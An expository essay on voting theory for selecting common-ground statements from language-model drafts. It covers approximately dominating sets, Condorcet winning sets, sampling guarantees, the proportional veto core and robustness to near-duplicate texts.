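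But the list can't stay the same length as the slate grows. Paul Erdős showed in 1963 that some tournaments on m responses have no dominating set smaller than order log m. Suppose a fair coin flip decides each pair in a slate of 1,024 responses. A given outsider beats all five members of a given set with probability 1/32, so the chance that none of the 1,019 outsiders does is about 9 × 10^−15. There are about 9 × 10^12 sets of five, so on average only 0.08 of them are dominating. More than 90 percent of these tournaments therefore need at least six responses. By McGarvey's theorem, each of these tournaments is the majority pattern of some electorate.

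McGarvey's electorates are very evenly divided, though. His construction for 1,024 responses uses about a million voters, and a margin of two votes decides every pair. A response outside a set may beat every member, but only by a margin too small for any practical survey to detect. Noga Alon and colleagues proved in 2006 that for any odd number n of voters, there is always a dominating set of order n log n at most, however many responses there are. The logarithmic growth in m therefore requires the number of voters to grow with the number of responses.

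### A list whose length does not depend on the slate

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections*, proved that the growth disappears if the group tolerates narrow defeats. For any ε > 0, every finite election has a list of k responses b₁, …, b_k, possibly with repeats, such that for every response x

(1/k) Σ P(x, b_i) ≤ 1/2 + ε, where k is about π/(8ε²).

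If the group draws one listed response at random, on average at most a share 1/2 + ε of the voters will prefer any given outside response x to it. At least one listed response must do as well against x as the average, so the list is also an approximately dominating set, meaning that each outside response wins at most a share 1/2 + ε of the votes against at least one listed response.

The guarantee for a random member is stronger, because the group can draw its text before anyone names a rival. On the circle, two opposite responses dominate everything, but a rival just behind one of them wins nearly all the voters against that response and half against the other, or about 75 percent on average. With k evenly spaced responses, the rival's average share is 1/2 + 1/(2k), so five responses are enough to reduce it to 60 percent.

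The formula π/(8ε²) leaves out smaller terms. Evaluating the expectation in the proof exactly shows that they shorten the list slightly.

| ε | Worst average defeat | π/(8ε²) | Length that suffices, from the exact expectation | Lengths that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60–40 | about 40 | 37 | up to 4 |
| 0.05 | 55–45 | about 157 | 151 | up to 9 |
| 0.01 | 51–49 | about 3,927 | about 3,890 | up to 49 |

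Even for a million responses, the exact dominating set has at most 19 members, about half as many as the theorem's list for ε = 0.1. The theorem becomes useful for much larger sets, such as all 10^1,000 possible paragraphs of 200 tokens. For that set, the elimination procedure could require up to 3,321 responses, while 37 are still enough for ε = 0.1.

Near-duplicates also cause fewer problems for approximately dominating sets. If a reworded copy beats a listed text by 51 to 49, an approximately dominating set with ε = 0.01 or more doesn't need another member to counter it, whereas an exact dominating set might.

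### The proof by sampling from a maximal lottery

The proof draws k responses from a maximal lottery over the whole slate. It then shows that some such draw must be a good list.

Each voter can order the responses from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability in the lottery. A response's position is the left end of its segment, which equals the total probability of everything the voter ranks below it. In the five-draft example, the lottery gives 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and d. For the voter who ranks the drafts d, a, e, b, c from best to worst, b occupies the line from 0 to 0.2, a from 0.2 to 0.8, and d from 0.8 to 1. Draft e has zero probability, so its segment has no length. Its position is 0.2 because this voter prefers it to a draw from the lottery one time in five.

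The average of x's positions over all voters is the average share of voters who prefer x to a draw from the lottery. This average is at most 1/2 for every x, because no response beats a maximal lottery on average.

Drawing a response from the lottery is the same as picking a uniformly random point on the voter's line and taking the segment it falls in. After k draws, x's position in the new list is the fraction of the k points that fall below x's old position. For example, if three draws produce a, b and d, e moves from 1/5 to 1/3 for this voter.

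A response can rise by at most the largest gap, over all positions r, between the fraction of random points below r and r. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in statistics is based on this gap. A sharp inequality by Pascal Massart shows that its expected value is about √(π/(8k)), or 0.63/√k. This value is the same for every voter and doesn't depend on the number of responses.

All the voters see the same k draws, so their errors are related, but the expected average error is still at most 0.63/√k. At least one possible set of k draws therefore has an average error no larger than this. For that set, the average position of every response is at most 1/2 + 0.63/√k. Setting the last term equal to ε gives k = π/(8ε²).

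### Why elections escape the factor of log m

The maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a two-player game. In a general zero-sum game, a player can also approximate an optimal strategy by sampling from it, but the proof has to bound the error against each of the opponent's m options separately, which takes on the order of log m/ε² draws. For 10^1,000 options and ε = 0.1, the usual calculation gives about 115,000 draws, compared with 37 for an election. Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi proved that the log m factor cannot be removed for general games.

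A voter's ranking links the errors of different responses. If x lies between two responses on her line, its new position must lie between their new positions. Checking about 1/ε evenly spaced points is therefore enough to bound the error for every response on the line, however many there are. This argument replaces log m with log(1/ε), and Massart's inequality removes the remaining logarithm.

The result depends on the sizes of the margins, which the sign version of the lottery leaves out. If every dominating set has more than k members, every lottery over k responses has a rival that beats it with certainty in the sign version. A short list can approximate the margin version for any electorate, but the sign version can need a list whose length grows with log m.

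Bourneuf, Charbit and Thomassé (2025), in *A Dense Neighborhood Lemma*, independently proved that approximately dominating sets of order 1/ε² exist. Their method treats near-ties as a third kind of result, alongside clear wins and clear losses. A large group of responses can't show a random-looking pattern of clear results, because the average voter's ranking would have to match the pattern noticeably more often than chance. This limits the tournament's complexity, measured by a version of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension from learning theory, and low complexity makes small dominating sets possible. The method applies to many structures besides elections, but its constants are much larger. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, report that it gives 5,227,032 responses at ε = 0.01. The method also doesn't provide a lottery over the set.

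The true length is still unknown. Charikar and colleagues constructed elections in which order 1/ε responses are necessary. Each response in their construction has a large set of voters who move it to the top and a small set who move it to the bottom. For any short list, they find a challenger supported by everyone who dislikes a listed response, and few of the challenger's opponents support any one listed response. Because the constant is small, their bound excludes nothing unless ε is below 1/800. Lin and colleagues improved the bound by proving that a set with fewer than 1/(2ε) members can fail, which gives the last column of the table. For ε = 0.1, the true length is therefore between 5 and 37. Charikar and colleagues conjecture that the true order is 1/ε².

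### Publishing the list

Such a list can also serve as a voting rule. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) propose publishing a list of fixed length and drawing the winner from it uniformly at random. Voters could then inspect every possible outcome before the draw, whereas a full maximal lottery may give small probabilities to very many responses.

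Cai and colleagues evaluate such rules by metric distortion, which assumes that voters prefer responses closer to them in some unknown space. Distortion is the ratio of the average distance to the chosen response to the smallest average distance to any response. A rule without randomness can't guarantee a ratio below 3. They prove that a uniform draw from a list of constant length can, if the rule combines approximate maximal lotteries with a related kind of lottery. They also show that every response with positive probability in a maximal lottery has a ratio below 8.13. That gives some protection against an unlucky draw, but only when distance explains the preferences. In general, the list's guarantee holds only on average, and a particular text in it may lose badly, as every response on the circle does.

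### Judging a set by its best member

If the group can issue several texts, it may need far fewer. *Condorcet Winning Sets*, by Elkind, Lang and Saffidine, proposed calling a set of options a Condorcet winning set if, for every option outside it, no more than half of the voters prefer that option to all the set's members. Each voter judges the set by her own favourite member, so voters can reject the same outside option in favour of different members.

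Elkind and colleagues showed that two responses are sometimes too few, but that a set of size logarithmic in m is always enough. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, showed that six responses are enough for any m, and Song and colleagues reduced the number to five.

A short version of the proof for five appears in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026). For any t between 0 and 1, they find a lottery such that at most a share 1 − t of the voters place any given response above position t on their lines. If the group draws five responses from this lottery, the chance that a voter finds none of them in the part of her line above t is at most t⁵. Some set of five therefore fails at most a share t⁵ of the voters in this way. A voter who prefers an outsider to the whole set either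 belongs to this share or places the outsider above t. At most

1 − t + t⁵

of the voters can do so. The minimum is 46.5 percent, at t ≈ 0.67. With four responses the same calculation gives 52.8 percent, just too much for a majority guarantee. The lottery is not the maximal lottery, and the proof establishes its existence with a fixed-point theorem that gives no practical way of finding it.

It is not yet known whether three or four responses are always enough. Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026), in *MILP the Gap*, described electorates by the share of voters with each ranking, so the number of voters doesn't matter. Their exhaustive computer search then showed that three responses are enough for any slate of up to eight. The research group Epoch AI has posted an unsolved challenge, *Condorcet Winning Sets*, to construct an election that needs four. Colinot and Newman (2026), in *Elections,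 Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs*, showed that the question is equivalent to one about directed graphs, which may make a proof or counterexample easier to find.

More is known when opinions have a simple structure. In *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections*, de Azevedo and Hennebelle (2026) proved that four responses suffice if drafts and voters are points in a plane and voters prefer closer drafts. The bus-lane drafts that differ in hours and enforcement money fit this description if straight-line distance captures how residents trade one against the other.

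### How a winning set can omit the Condorcet winner

Suppose each of the association's five members has a different favourite draft, and all five rank the same compromise second. The compromise beats every favourite 4–1, so it is the Condorcet winner. But any three of the favourites form a Condorcet winning set, even though the set leaves out the compromise. Three members have their first choice in the set, so at most two could prefer another draft to all three.

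Such a set is a poor shortlist for an association that must issue one paragraph, because whichever draft it picks from the set, four of the five members would prefer the compromise. An exact dominating set must include the compromise, as must an approximately dominating set with ε below 0.3. If the association could publish three alternative statements for members to sign, the three favourites would be a reasonable choice.

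Song and colleagues argue that when the list is long, both kinds of set give weak grounds for rejecting a proposal. Each voter may prefer only one of 20 selected texts to it, or a single selected text may narrowly beat it. They suggest comparing an outsider with each voter's t-th favourite member instead. A set passes if, for every outsider, at most a share α of the voters prefer the outsider to that member. As t grows, the necessary set size approaches t/α. With α = 1/2, the set has about 2t members, so each voter's t-th favourite is roughly their median member, and no majority prefers an outsider to it. This standard is better suited to selecting many conference papers than to selecting one statement.

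### What random rankings require

Lin and colleagues studied both kinds of set under uniformly random rankings, since worst-case elections may not resemble typical ones. They fixed a large panel and let the slate grow without limit. The table compares their results with the worst case for sets of five. The middle column gives the largest share of voters who prefer an outsider to all five members. The last column gives the share that an outsider can win against every member separately.

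| Preferences | Against the set as a whole | Against every member separately |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | between 33.3% and 46.5% | between 60% and 75.1% |
| Random rankings, large fixed panel, growing slate | 20% | 60% |
| Random rankings, fixed slate, growing electorate | 16.7% | 50% |

For a set of k, the figures in the second row are 1/k and 1/2 + 1/(2k). The first follows from the earlier result that, in a long enough slate, every response has a rival that all voters, or all but one, prefer. At least 1/k of the voters share the same favourite in the set. Nearly all of these voters prefer that favourite's rival to it, and therefore to every response in the set. To keep support for any outside response close to this limit, Lin and colleagues divide the panel into k groups and choose for each group a response that suits it especially well.

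The second figure comes from a hypothetical challenger that ranks just above one member of the set, chosen at random separately for each voter. It beats a given member whenever that member is chosen, which happens with probability 1/k. If the members are evenly matched, it also wins about half of the remaining cases, for a total of 1/2 + 1/(2k). If they are not, choosing members with unequal probabilities lets the challenger do at least as well. A sufficiently long random slate almost certainly contains a real response that behaves like this challenger.

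So with random rankings, six responses are enough to ensure that no response outside the set gets more than 60 percent of the vote against every member, compared with 37 in the general guarantee. But the slates in these limits can be extremely long. If the slate is fixed and the electorate is very large, random rankings make every pair of responses nearly tied, so even a single response is approximately dominating. Neither limit describes a group with a few shared positions and a moderate number of drafts.

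### Two limits of the theorem

The list for ε = 0.1 has 37 entries regardless of the number of responses, but the proof draws them from the maximal lottery of the full election. Computing that lottery requires the share P(y,z) for every pair, and nobody can collect these shares for everything a language model could write. A group can compute the lottery of a slate, but then the guarantee covers only that slate. The theorem also applies equally to every possible text, whatever its probability under the generator distribution D, so its list may include texts that the model almost never produces.

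The theorem also requires a finite number of responses. If voters always prefer a larger integer, as in the earlier example, every finite list is beaten by any integer larger than all those on it. The proof fails at its first step because there is no maximal lottery to sample.

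## Guarantees from random samples of a model's output

A slate is a random sample of the model's output, so a text that does well against the others on the slate will probably do well against most of the drafts the group never saw. Pollsters use the same reasoning to estimate a whole country's opinion from a few hundred answers. The goal is now to find a text that beats all but a share ε of what D produces.

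The calculations that follow assume that the texts are drawn independently from a single distribution D and that the group knows which of any two texts a majority prefers. Twenty different drafts requested in one reply are not independent, because each draft depends on the ones before it. If a sample of voters judges the pairs, the chance that the sample gets a majority wrong adds to the chance of drawing an unlucky slate of texts.

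### When the slate has a Condorcet winner

Suppose the group draws m texts and one of them beats all the others. A direct calculation limits how bad that winner can be. Take any one draw that loses to more than a share ε of D. Each of the other m − 1 draws fails to beat it with probability less than 1 − ε, so it survives them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−1). There are m draws, so the chance that the slate has a Condorcet winner that loses to more than ε of D is at most

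m(1 − ε)^(m−1).

With m = 200 and ε = 0.05 this is 0.7 percent. A group that finds a Condorcet winner among 200 drafts can therefore say, with over 99 percent confidence, that no more than 5 percent of the model's output beats it. With 16 drafts, the number the Habermas machine samples at a time, the group can say with 95 percent confidence only that the winner loses to at most 32 percent of the output. These guarantees don't depend on how many texts are possible or how many people vote. Finding the winner of 200 drafts, or showing that there is none, takes at most 391 votes with the bracket method.

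The bound is conservative when ε is small, because few texts lose so rarely. If the model never repeats itself exactly, the texts that lose to at most a share x of D can make up at most 2x of D, because every pair of them has a loser. Taking this into account lowers the bound on the failure chance for 200 drafts from 0.7 percent to about 0.08 percent.

The confidence level concerns the chance that a winner appears and is bad, which differs from the chance that a winner is bad once it has appeared. On the circle, where every response loses to half of the others, five random responses have a Condorcet winner 31 percent of the time, and that winner is always bad. The formula gives the same 31 percent as ε approaches 1/2, so the example is consistent with it, but a group that expects winners to be rare should trust a winner less when one appears.

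Testing a chosen text on new draws avoids this problem. If a text loses to more than 5 percent of D, the probability that it beats all 90 new draws is below 1 percent. The factor of m disappears because the group chose the text before seeing the new draws. The text doesn't have to come from D, so a member of the association could write it, or a different prompt could produce it.

### How much a Copeland winner beats

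Many slates have no Condorcet winner, but every slate has a Copeland winner. A response's true Copeland score is the share of D that it beats, and the slate gives an estimate based on m − 1 independent opponents. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for one response misses by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2(m − 1)t²). Adding up this chance over all m responses shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within

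√(ln(2m/δ) / (2(m − 1)))

of the truth. For δ = 0.05 this is 15 percentage points with 200 drafts and 7 with 1,000. With 16 drafts it is 46 points, which is nearly useless.

The average sampled score is exactly 1/2, so the Copeland winner's sampled score is at least 1/2, and its true score is at least 1/2 minus the sampling error. No stronger guarantee holds in general, because on the circle every response beats exactly half of D. But a particular sample may justify a stronger claim. For example, if the Copeland winner of 200 drafts beats 90 percent of the others, we can be 95 percent confident that it beats at least 75 percent of D.

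Borda scores obey the same inequality and are easier to measure. If each duel uses a newly drawn opponent and a random voter, 738 duels are enough to estimate a text's Borda score to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Measuring a Copeland score, by contrast, requires determining the true majority against each opponent.

### Short lists and lotteries

A group can also pick a short list from its draws. Suppose it draws N texts and chooses k of them so that none of the other N − k beats every member of the list. For any fixed choice of k draws, if more than a share ε of D beats the whole list, then all the remaining draws fail to do so with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). There are at most N^k ways of choosing the list. Multiplying the two and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of D that beats the whole list is at most

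(k ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (N − k).

The argument holds however the group chose the list and however it defines a defeat. For example, the group may count only clear defeats, such as 60–40 or worse. When k = 1, the argument reduces to the calculation for a Condorcet winner.

The elimination procedure described earlier always finds a list that no other draw beats, with about log₂ N members. The table gives each method's guarantees at 95 percent confidence.

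| Draws | A Condorcet winner loses to at most | The Copeland winner beats at least | Length of list | Share of D that may beat the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32.0% | 6.1% | 4 | no guarantee |
| 50 | 13.2% | 23.4% | 5 | 50.2% |
| 200 | 4.1% | 35.5% | 7 | 20.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 42.9% | 9 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 47.5% | 13 | 1.2% |

An association that must issue one text can't publish all nine. It can pick one at random, but the guarantee for the list gives little assurance about a single random member. The result of Charikar and colleagues covers this case by supplying 37 entries such that no text in the slate wins more than 60 percent of the vote, on average, against a random one of the 37. With k = 37, the formula extends this guarantee to all but 3.5 percent of D when N is 10,000, and to all but 27 percent when N is 1,000.

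The slate's maximal lottery can do better if it is concentrated on a few texts. If N + 1 texts are drawn and one is set aside at random, that text can beat the maximal lottery over the other N only if it is one of the s texts with positive probability in the lottery over all N + 1. Any other text doesn't beat the full lottery, and removing it leaves that lottery unchanged. The chance of setting aside one of the s texts is s/(N + 1), so on average at most this share of D beats the slate's maximal lottery, provided the number of voters is odd and there are no exact repeats. With 200 draws and five texts in the lottery, the share is 2.5 percent. If the lottery spreads over half of the slate, the bound is only about 50 percent, and the list of 37 is the better choice.

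### A veto for every coalition

Because all of these guarantees are based on majority votes, a text can beat 99 percent of D and still be the worst possible text for 49 percent of the voters. Chooi and colleagues argue that such a text isn't common ground, and they propose a different standard based on the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

The idea is that a group of voters can block a text if its members agree on enough texts that they would all rather have. A larger group needs fewer of them. Formally, a coalition T of the n voters blocks a text a, up to an allowance ε, if there is a set S of texts that every member prefers to a and

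D(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε,

where D(S) is the probability that the model writes a text in S. The ε-proportional veto core consists of the texts that no coalition can block. A text's critical ε is the smallest allowance that puts it in the core, so a value near zero means that the text is close to common ground.

A simpler form of the condition is often enough. A coalition that makes up a share t of the voters can block every text of the kind it likes least if such texts make up less than t − ε of D. With ε = 0.02, for example, 30 percent of the residents can keep out the kind of draft they like least if it makes up less than 28 percent of the model's output.

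In the five-draft example from the start, with each draft equally likely and ε = 0, the core is {b, c}. Two of the five voters rank a last. They block it because they prefer 80 percent of D to it, and 0.8 is more than 1 − 0.4. The two voters with the ballot a, b, c, d, e block e in the same way. Four voters block d because they prefer both b and c, which make up 40 percent of D, and 0.4 is more than 1 − 0.8. The core therefore includes c, the Borda winner, but not a, which is the Copeland winner and has probability 3/5 in the maximal lottery.

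On the circle, the core excludes no response. A rival just behind a response x wins 99 percent of the voters, but the texts that all those voters prefer to x make up only 1 percent of D, which is just too little to exclude x from the core.

Moulin's proportional rule gives coalitions about as much power as they can have without emptying the core. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), he showed that his core is never empty and is the smallest of the cores such rules produce. With two voters, it consists of the responses that are in the top half of both ballots, except those for which both voters prefer the same alternative.

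The allowance ε is necessary when there are infinitely many texts. In the earlier example of integers drawn with probability 2^(−k), all the voters together block every integer when ε = 0, because the next integer is always better and has positive probability. With ε = 0.01, every integer from 7 upward is in the core.

### Finding a text that no coalition can block

Chooi and colleagues prove that, for any ε above zero, the core makes up at least a share ε of D. Let the n voters take turns, each vetoing the remaining texts she likes least until she has removed a share (1 − ε)/n of D, so that a share ε survives. Suppose a coalition T could block a surviving text a with a set S of texts that all its members prefer to a. Each member of T vetoed only texts she likes less than a, so T's vetoes don't overlap with S. These vetoes cover |T|(1 − ε)/n of D, which leaves at most 1 − |T|/n + ε for S,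 too little to block a.

A slate of ln(1/δ)/ε draws therefore contains a member of the core with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, 60 drafts are enough, though the group still has to find out which of them is in the core.

To see why that is harder, suppose the model writes only two texts and half of the voters prefer each. If D produces the first text 56 percent of the time and ε is 0.05, the voters who prefer the first text can block the second, because 0.56 exceeds 0.55. If the percentages are the other way round, they can't, and the first text loses instead. Four draws include the right text with a probability of 96 percent. To tell 56–44 from 44–56 with 95 percent confidence takes about 185. In general this takes on the order of 1/ε² draws, and a similar example with 56 percent of the voters on one side shows that the group needs as many voters' answers. (The original proof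 uses a share of exactly 1/2 + ε, which the strict inequality in the definition just fails to block, so the numbers here are slightly larger.)

Their algorithm matches these limits up to logarithmic factors, and it is simple. The group draws τ texts. A randomly chosen voter removes the one she likes least, then another random voter removes her least favourite of the rest, and so on until one text remains. That text is in the core of the sample, by the same reasoning as in the proof above. It is also in the true core, up to ε, with probability at least 1 − δ if

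τ = (8/ε²) ln( (32/(ε²δ)) ln(32/(ε²δ)) ).

This number doesn't grow with the population, even though the number of possible coalitions doubles with every added voter, because the proof needs to check only one coalition for each sampled text. If a sampled text lies outside the true core, some coalition T and set S block it by more than ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of T among the sampled voters and the share of S among the sampled texts are each within ε/4 of their true values. The sampled members of T can then block the text in the sample too, so it can't be the one that remains.

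Voters find it easier to compare two texts than to pick the worst of thousands. A voter can find her least favourite of s texts in s − 1 comparisons by always carrying the worse text forward, so the whole procedure takes τ(τ − 1)/2 of them. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 10,800 texts and 58 million comparisons, and the first voter would have to read some 1.6 million words. (In the authors' simulations, far smaller samples did well.)

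Chooi and colleagues show that, with n voters and m = kn + 1 texts, any method that finds an exact member of the core of a finite sample needs at least about nm/2 comparisons in the worst case. This is because each voter can block her k lowest-ranked texts on her own, so the chosen text has to avoid all of these lists. The carry-forward method matches this bound. A method designed to find a member of the approximate core directly might need fewer comparisons.

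### The case against majority rule, and a reply

The Habermas machine chooses its statements with the Schulze rule, which selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Its developers found that minority opinions had some influence on the winning statements. Chooi and colleagues object that this was true only on average in those experiments, and that the rule does not guarantee it for any particular group. The veto core protects every coalition in every case, including those nobody identified in advance.

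The protection can be strong. In the example of the rare insult that a slight majority prefers, the insult makes up 1 percent of D, so with ε = 0.05 any coalition of just over 6 percent of the voters can block it.

I think this is persuasive for a statement that speaks for everyone. But a majoritarian has good answers too, including one from the five-draft example. Three of the five members prefer a to b, and three prefer a to c. If the association issues b because two members rank a last, it gives two people's dislike more weight than three people's preference. It does so without knowing how strongly anyone feels, since a member may rank a text last because it is offensive or merely because it is fifth best.

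The core can also favour a minority only because the model generates more of the drafts that the minority prefers. Suppose 80 percent of the drafts support an all-day bus lane and 20 percent support a peak-hour lane. Three quarters of the residents prefer every peak-hour draft to every all-day draft, and the rest prefer the reverse. With ε = 0.02, the minority can block all the peak-hour drafts, because their 20 percent share is below the limit of 25 − 2 = 23 percent. The majority can't block the all-day drafts, because their 80 percent share is above the limit of 75 − 2 = 73 percent. The core then contains only texts that 75 percent of the residents rank below every peak-hour draft.

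The chosen text also stays in the core if the model can write texts that every voter prefers to it, but writes them with probability less than ε. A Condorcet comparison would reject the chosen text if one of those better texts were on the slate.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a welfare argument for majority-based choice, based on a result by Gölz and others. The result assumes that voters have utilities between 0 and 1 and pick the better of two texts more reliably when the difference in utility is larger, with a parameter η measuring how reliable they are. If each voter answers only one question, every rule in the worst case falls short of the best average utility by a factor of at least about η/2, and the maximal lottery achieves this limit. Borda's rule can fall short by a factor of at least about η. Majority margins therefore carry information about how much people gain, though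 the guarantee weakens as η grows.

The two standards can be combined by applying an ordinary voting rule only to texts in the core, which Chooi and colleagues suggest as one option. In the five-draft example, this leaves b and c, and b wins 3–2. The association would give up the majority's favourite, but the majority would still choose among the texts that no coalition can block.

### What the model rarely writes

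Every guarantee so far measures its exceptions by their probability under D, which depends on the model and the prompt. If a Condorcet winner loses to 2 percent of D, those may be the texts that everyone would have liked best. If the model writes the ideal text once in a million draws, a group needs about three million drafts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of these sets of 50, and they concluded that models repeat themselves heavily.

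Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Two responses to the same prompt that express different ideas still have a similarity above 0.8 20 to 32 percent of the time, because they share a topic and a format. Pairs in the original data exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but the similarity score overstates it.

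Their count of ideas is more informative for a voting group. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses. There were 36 other comparisons, 23 of which appeared in fewer than seven responses each. Much of that variety came from responses that offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 617 responses that committed to one, 85.1 percent compared time to a river, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared.

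With output like that, a slate of 16 would contain on average two or three drafts about something other than a river, and 8 percent of slates would contain none. Because ε measures a share of texts, an exception of 5 percent could cover several whole ideas, and these could be a large share of all the ideas in the output. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so this is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

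Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity of responses, while Jiang and colleagues found that 81 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7 under a sampling method designed for diversity. A group can use varied prompts to look for candidates and still test its choice on fresh draws from the distribution D it has agreed on, because the test doesn't depend on where the candidate came from.

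### Near-duplicates

The repetition also affects which draft wins. Suppose the model writes draft d of the five-draft example 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Draft a loses to d, so it now beats only 30 percent of the output, while b and c both beat d, so each beats 70 percent. The Copeland winner changes from a to b or c although no voter's preferences have changed, and a's Borda score falls below 1/2. According to Halpern and colleagues, this happens easily with generated text because a model's output clusters around a few answers, and the number of variants of each answer on a slate reflects sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences.

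A Condorcet winner doesn't have this problem, since it also beats extra copies of its rivals. Rules that ignore exact clones seem to offer the same protection more widely, but it doesn't necessarily extend to near-duplicates. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other. He studies three clone-proof rules: Schulze; instant runoff, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote; and Ranked Pairs, which accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.

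He asks only that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the outcome, counting a win for either as the same outcome. With four or more candidates, all three rules fail this requirement for any positive share. In one of his constructions, scaled to 1,300 voters, 1,287 rank a and b side by side. Under Schulze and Ranked Pairs, a wins, but removing b makes c the winner, and removing a makes d the winner.

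Except for a against b, however, the majorities in this example are extremely narrow. The widest is 12 votes out of 1,300, and c and d tie. A voter who ranks two texts next to each other places both above or both below any third text. So if 1 percent of voters rank another text between them, the two texts' vote shares against any third text differ by at most 1 percentage point. Near-clones can therefore get different results against a third text only when both contests are close.

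Delemazure also proves that any rule which always selects a Condorcet winner passes his weaker test when such a winner exists. With an odd number of voters, Schulze and Ranked Pairs also pass when the Smith set has at most three members. In data from Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure skating, removing one of two near-clones changed the result less often the closer the two were, especially under the clone-proof rules. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that adding up to 1,000 noisy copies of prompts on which one model did badly increasingly skewed models' Elo ratings, which depend on average performance, but only mildly affected ratings from a clone-proof equilibrium.

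Near-duplicates make clone-proof rules unreliable mainly when the voters are almost evenly divided. They affect Borda and Copeland scores even when every majority is large, because each copy counts as another opponent.

### Giving crowded texts less weight

One remedy is to give less weight to responses that have close neighbours. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, represent each response as a point in a space of possible texts. A response's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response in the slate.

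Their illustration uses a square with sides of length 1 and responses at three of its corners.

| Response | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-duplicate | – | 0.395 |

The two close responses now have a combined weight of 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 that one of them had alone. If all responses counted equally, their share would have risen from a third to a half.

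The method then fits a numerical score to voters' comparisons, weighting each comparison by the product of the two responses' weights. The usual unweighted fit ranks responses by their average win rate, or Borda score, which near-duplicates distort. The weighted fit ranks them by a weighted average of win rates instead. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently close duplicate changes the weighted scores arbitrarily little, provided that voters' preferences vary smoothly over the space.

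The researchers tried both versions on descriptions of Paris, with a language model standing in for three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, romance scored highest at first, but art did after they added near-duplicates. The weighted scores stayed about the same. The researchers say this single constructed case doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

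The table also shows that the original response at (1, 1) lost almost all of its weight to a newcomer a short distance away. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) criticises the method because close texts can get very different weights and the weights jump when two texts coincide. This unevenness does little harm to a Borda score, because voters treat the two texts almost alike as opponents and only their combined weight matters. It would matter if the group used the weights directly, for example to decide how often to show each text.

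Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that if symmetric texts must get equal weights and a cluster's total weight must stay nearly constant as it gains members, then some nearly identical texts must get very different weights. They therefore allow the total weight to change near a new duplicate but require the duplicate to have almost no effect farther away, and they construct weights of this kind for ordinary Euclidean space.

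Both methods need a measure of distance between texts, and Procaccia and colleagues' method also needs a definition of the whole space. For Paris, they used a high-dimensional cube. Most of the cube presumably corresponds to no text, but other choices gave similar results. In effect, the weighting replaces the model's D with a uniform distribution over an embedding. Halpern and colleagues write that the designer no longer has to detect duplicates but has to specify "when responses count as close".

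### Who chooses D

A uniform distribution over texts can miss the ones voters like, even though it seems neutral. Chooi and colleagues imagine 100 voters and a continuous range of texts from 0 to 1. Ninety-nine voters like only the text at 0, and one likes only the text at 1. Single points have no weight in a uniform distribution, so Borda's rule may select a text in between that nobody likes, and the veto core can exclude both ends, depending on how it breaks ties.

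The paper also considers weighting texts by how much voters value them. Each voter spreads one unit of utility over the texts, and D is the average of these distributions. If at least a share 1/2 + ε of the voters rank one text first and that text holds more than half of the total utility, it is the only text in the core. This is a sensible interpretation of D, but a group that already knew everyone's utilities would have little need to vote.

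Weights are easier to get from voters' ballots. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a veto core in which a response's weight is proportional to the number of voters who rank it among their top k. In the five-draft example with the same ballots and k = 1, drafts a and c have a weight of 0.4 each, d has 0.2, and b and e have none. Two voters rank a last, but the drafts they prefer to it now have only 60 percent of the total weight, which is just too little to block it. Draft a is therefore acceptable again, and the core grows from {b, c} to {a, b, c}. But these weights cover only texts that voters have ranked, so they can't replace D across everything the model might write.

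For generated text, Chooi and colleagues suggest using a model that voters accept as neutral. This might be a base model, which lacks the later training that shapes a chatbot's behaviour, since earlier research found base models more politically moderate. Another option is to pick a random voter, describe her to the model and ask it to write from her point of view, so that D reflects the population.

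These two suggestions can lead to opposite results. If 51 percent of the voters want the insult and the model writes each statement from a random voter's perspective, about 51 percent of the statements may be insulting. The other 49 percent of voters can no longer block them, since they can block only a kind of text that makes up less than 49 percent of D. With ε = 0.01, the majority can now block all the neutral statements. When there are only two kinds of text and D mirrors the voters, the veto core follows the majority's preference.

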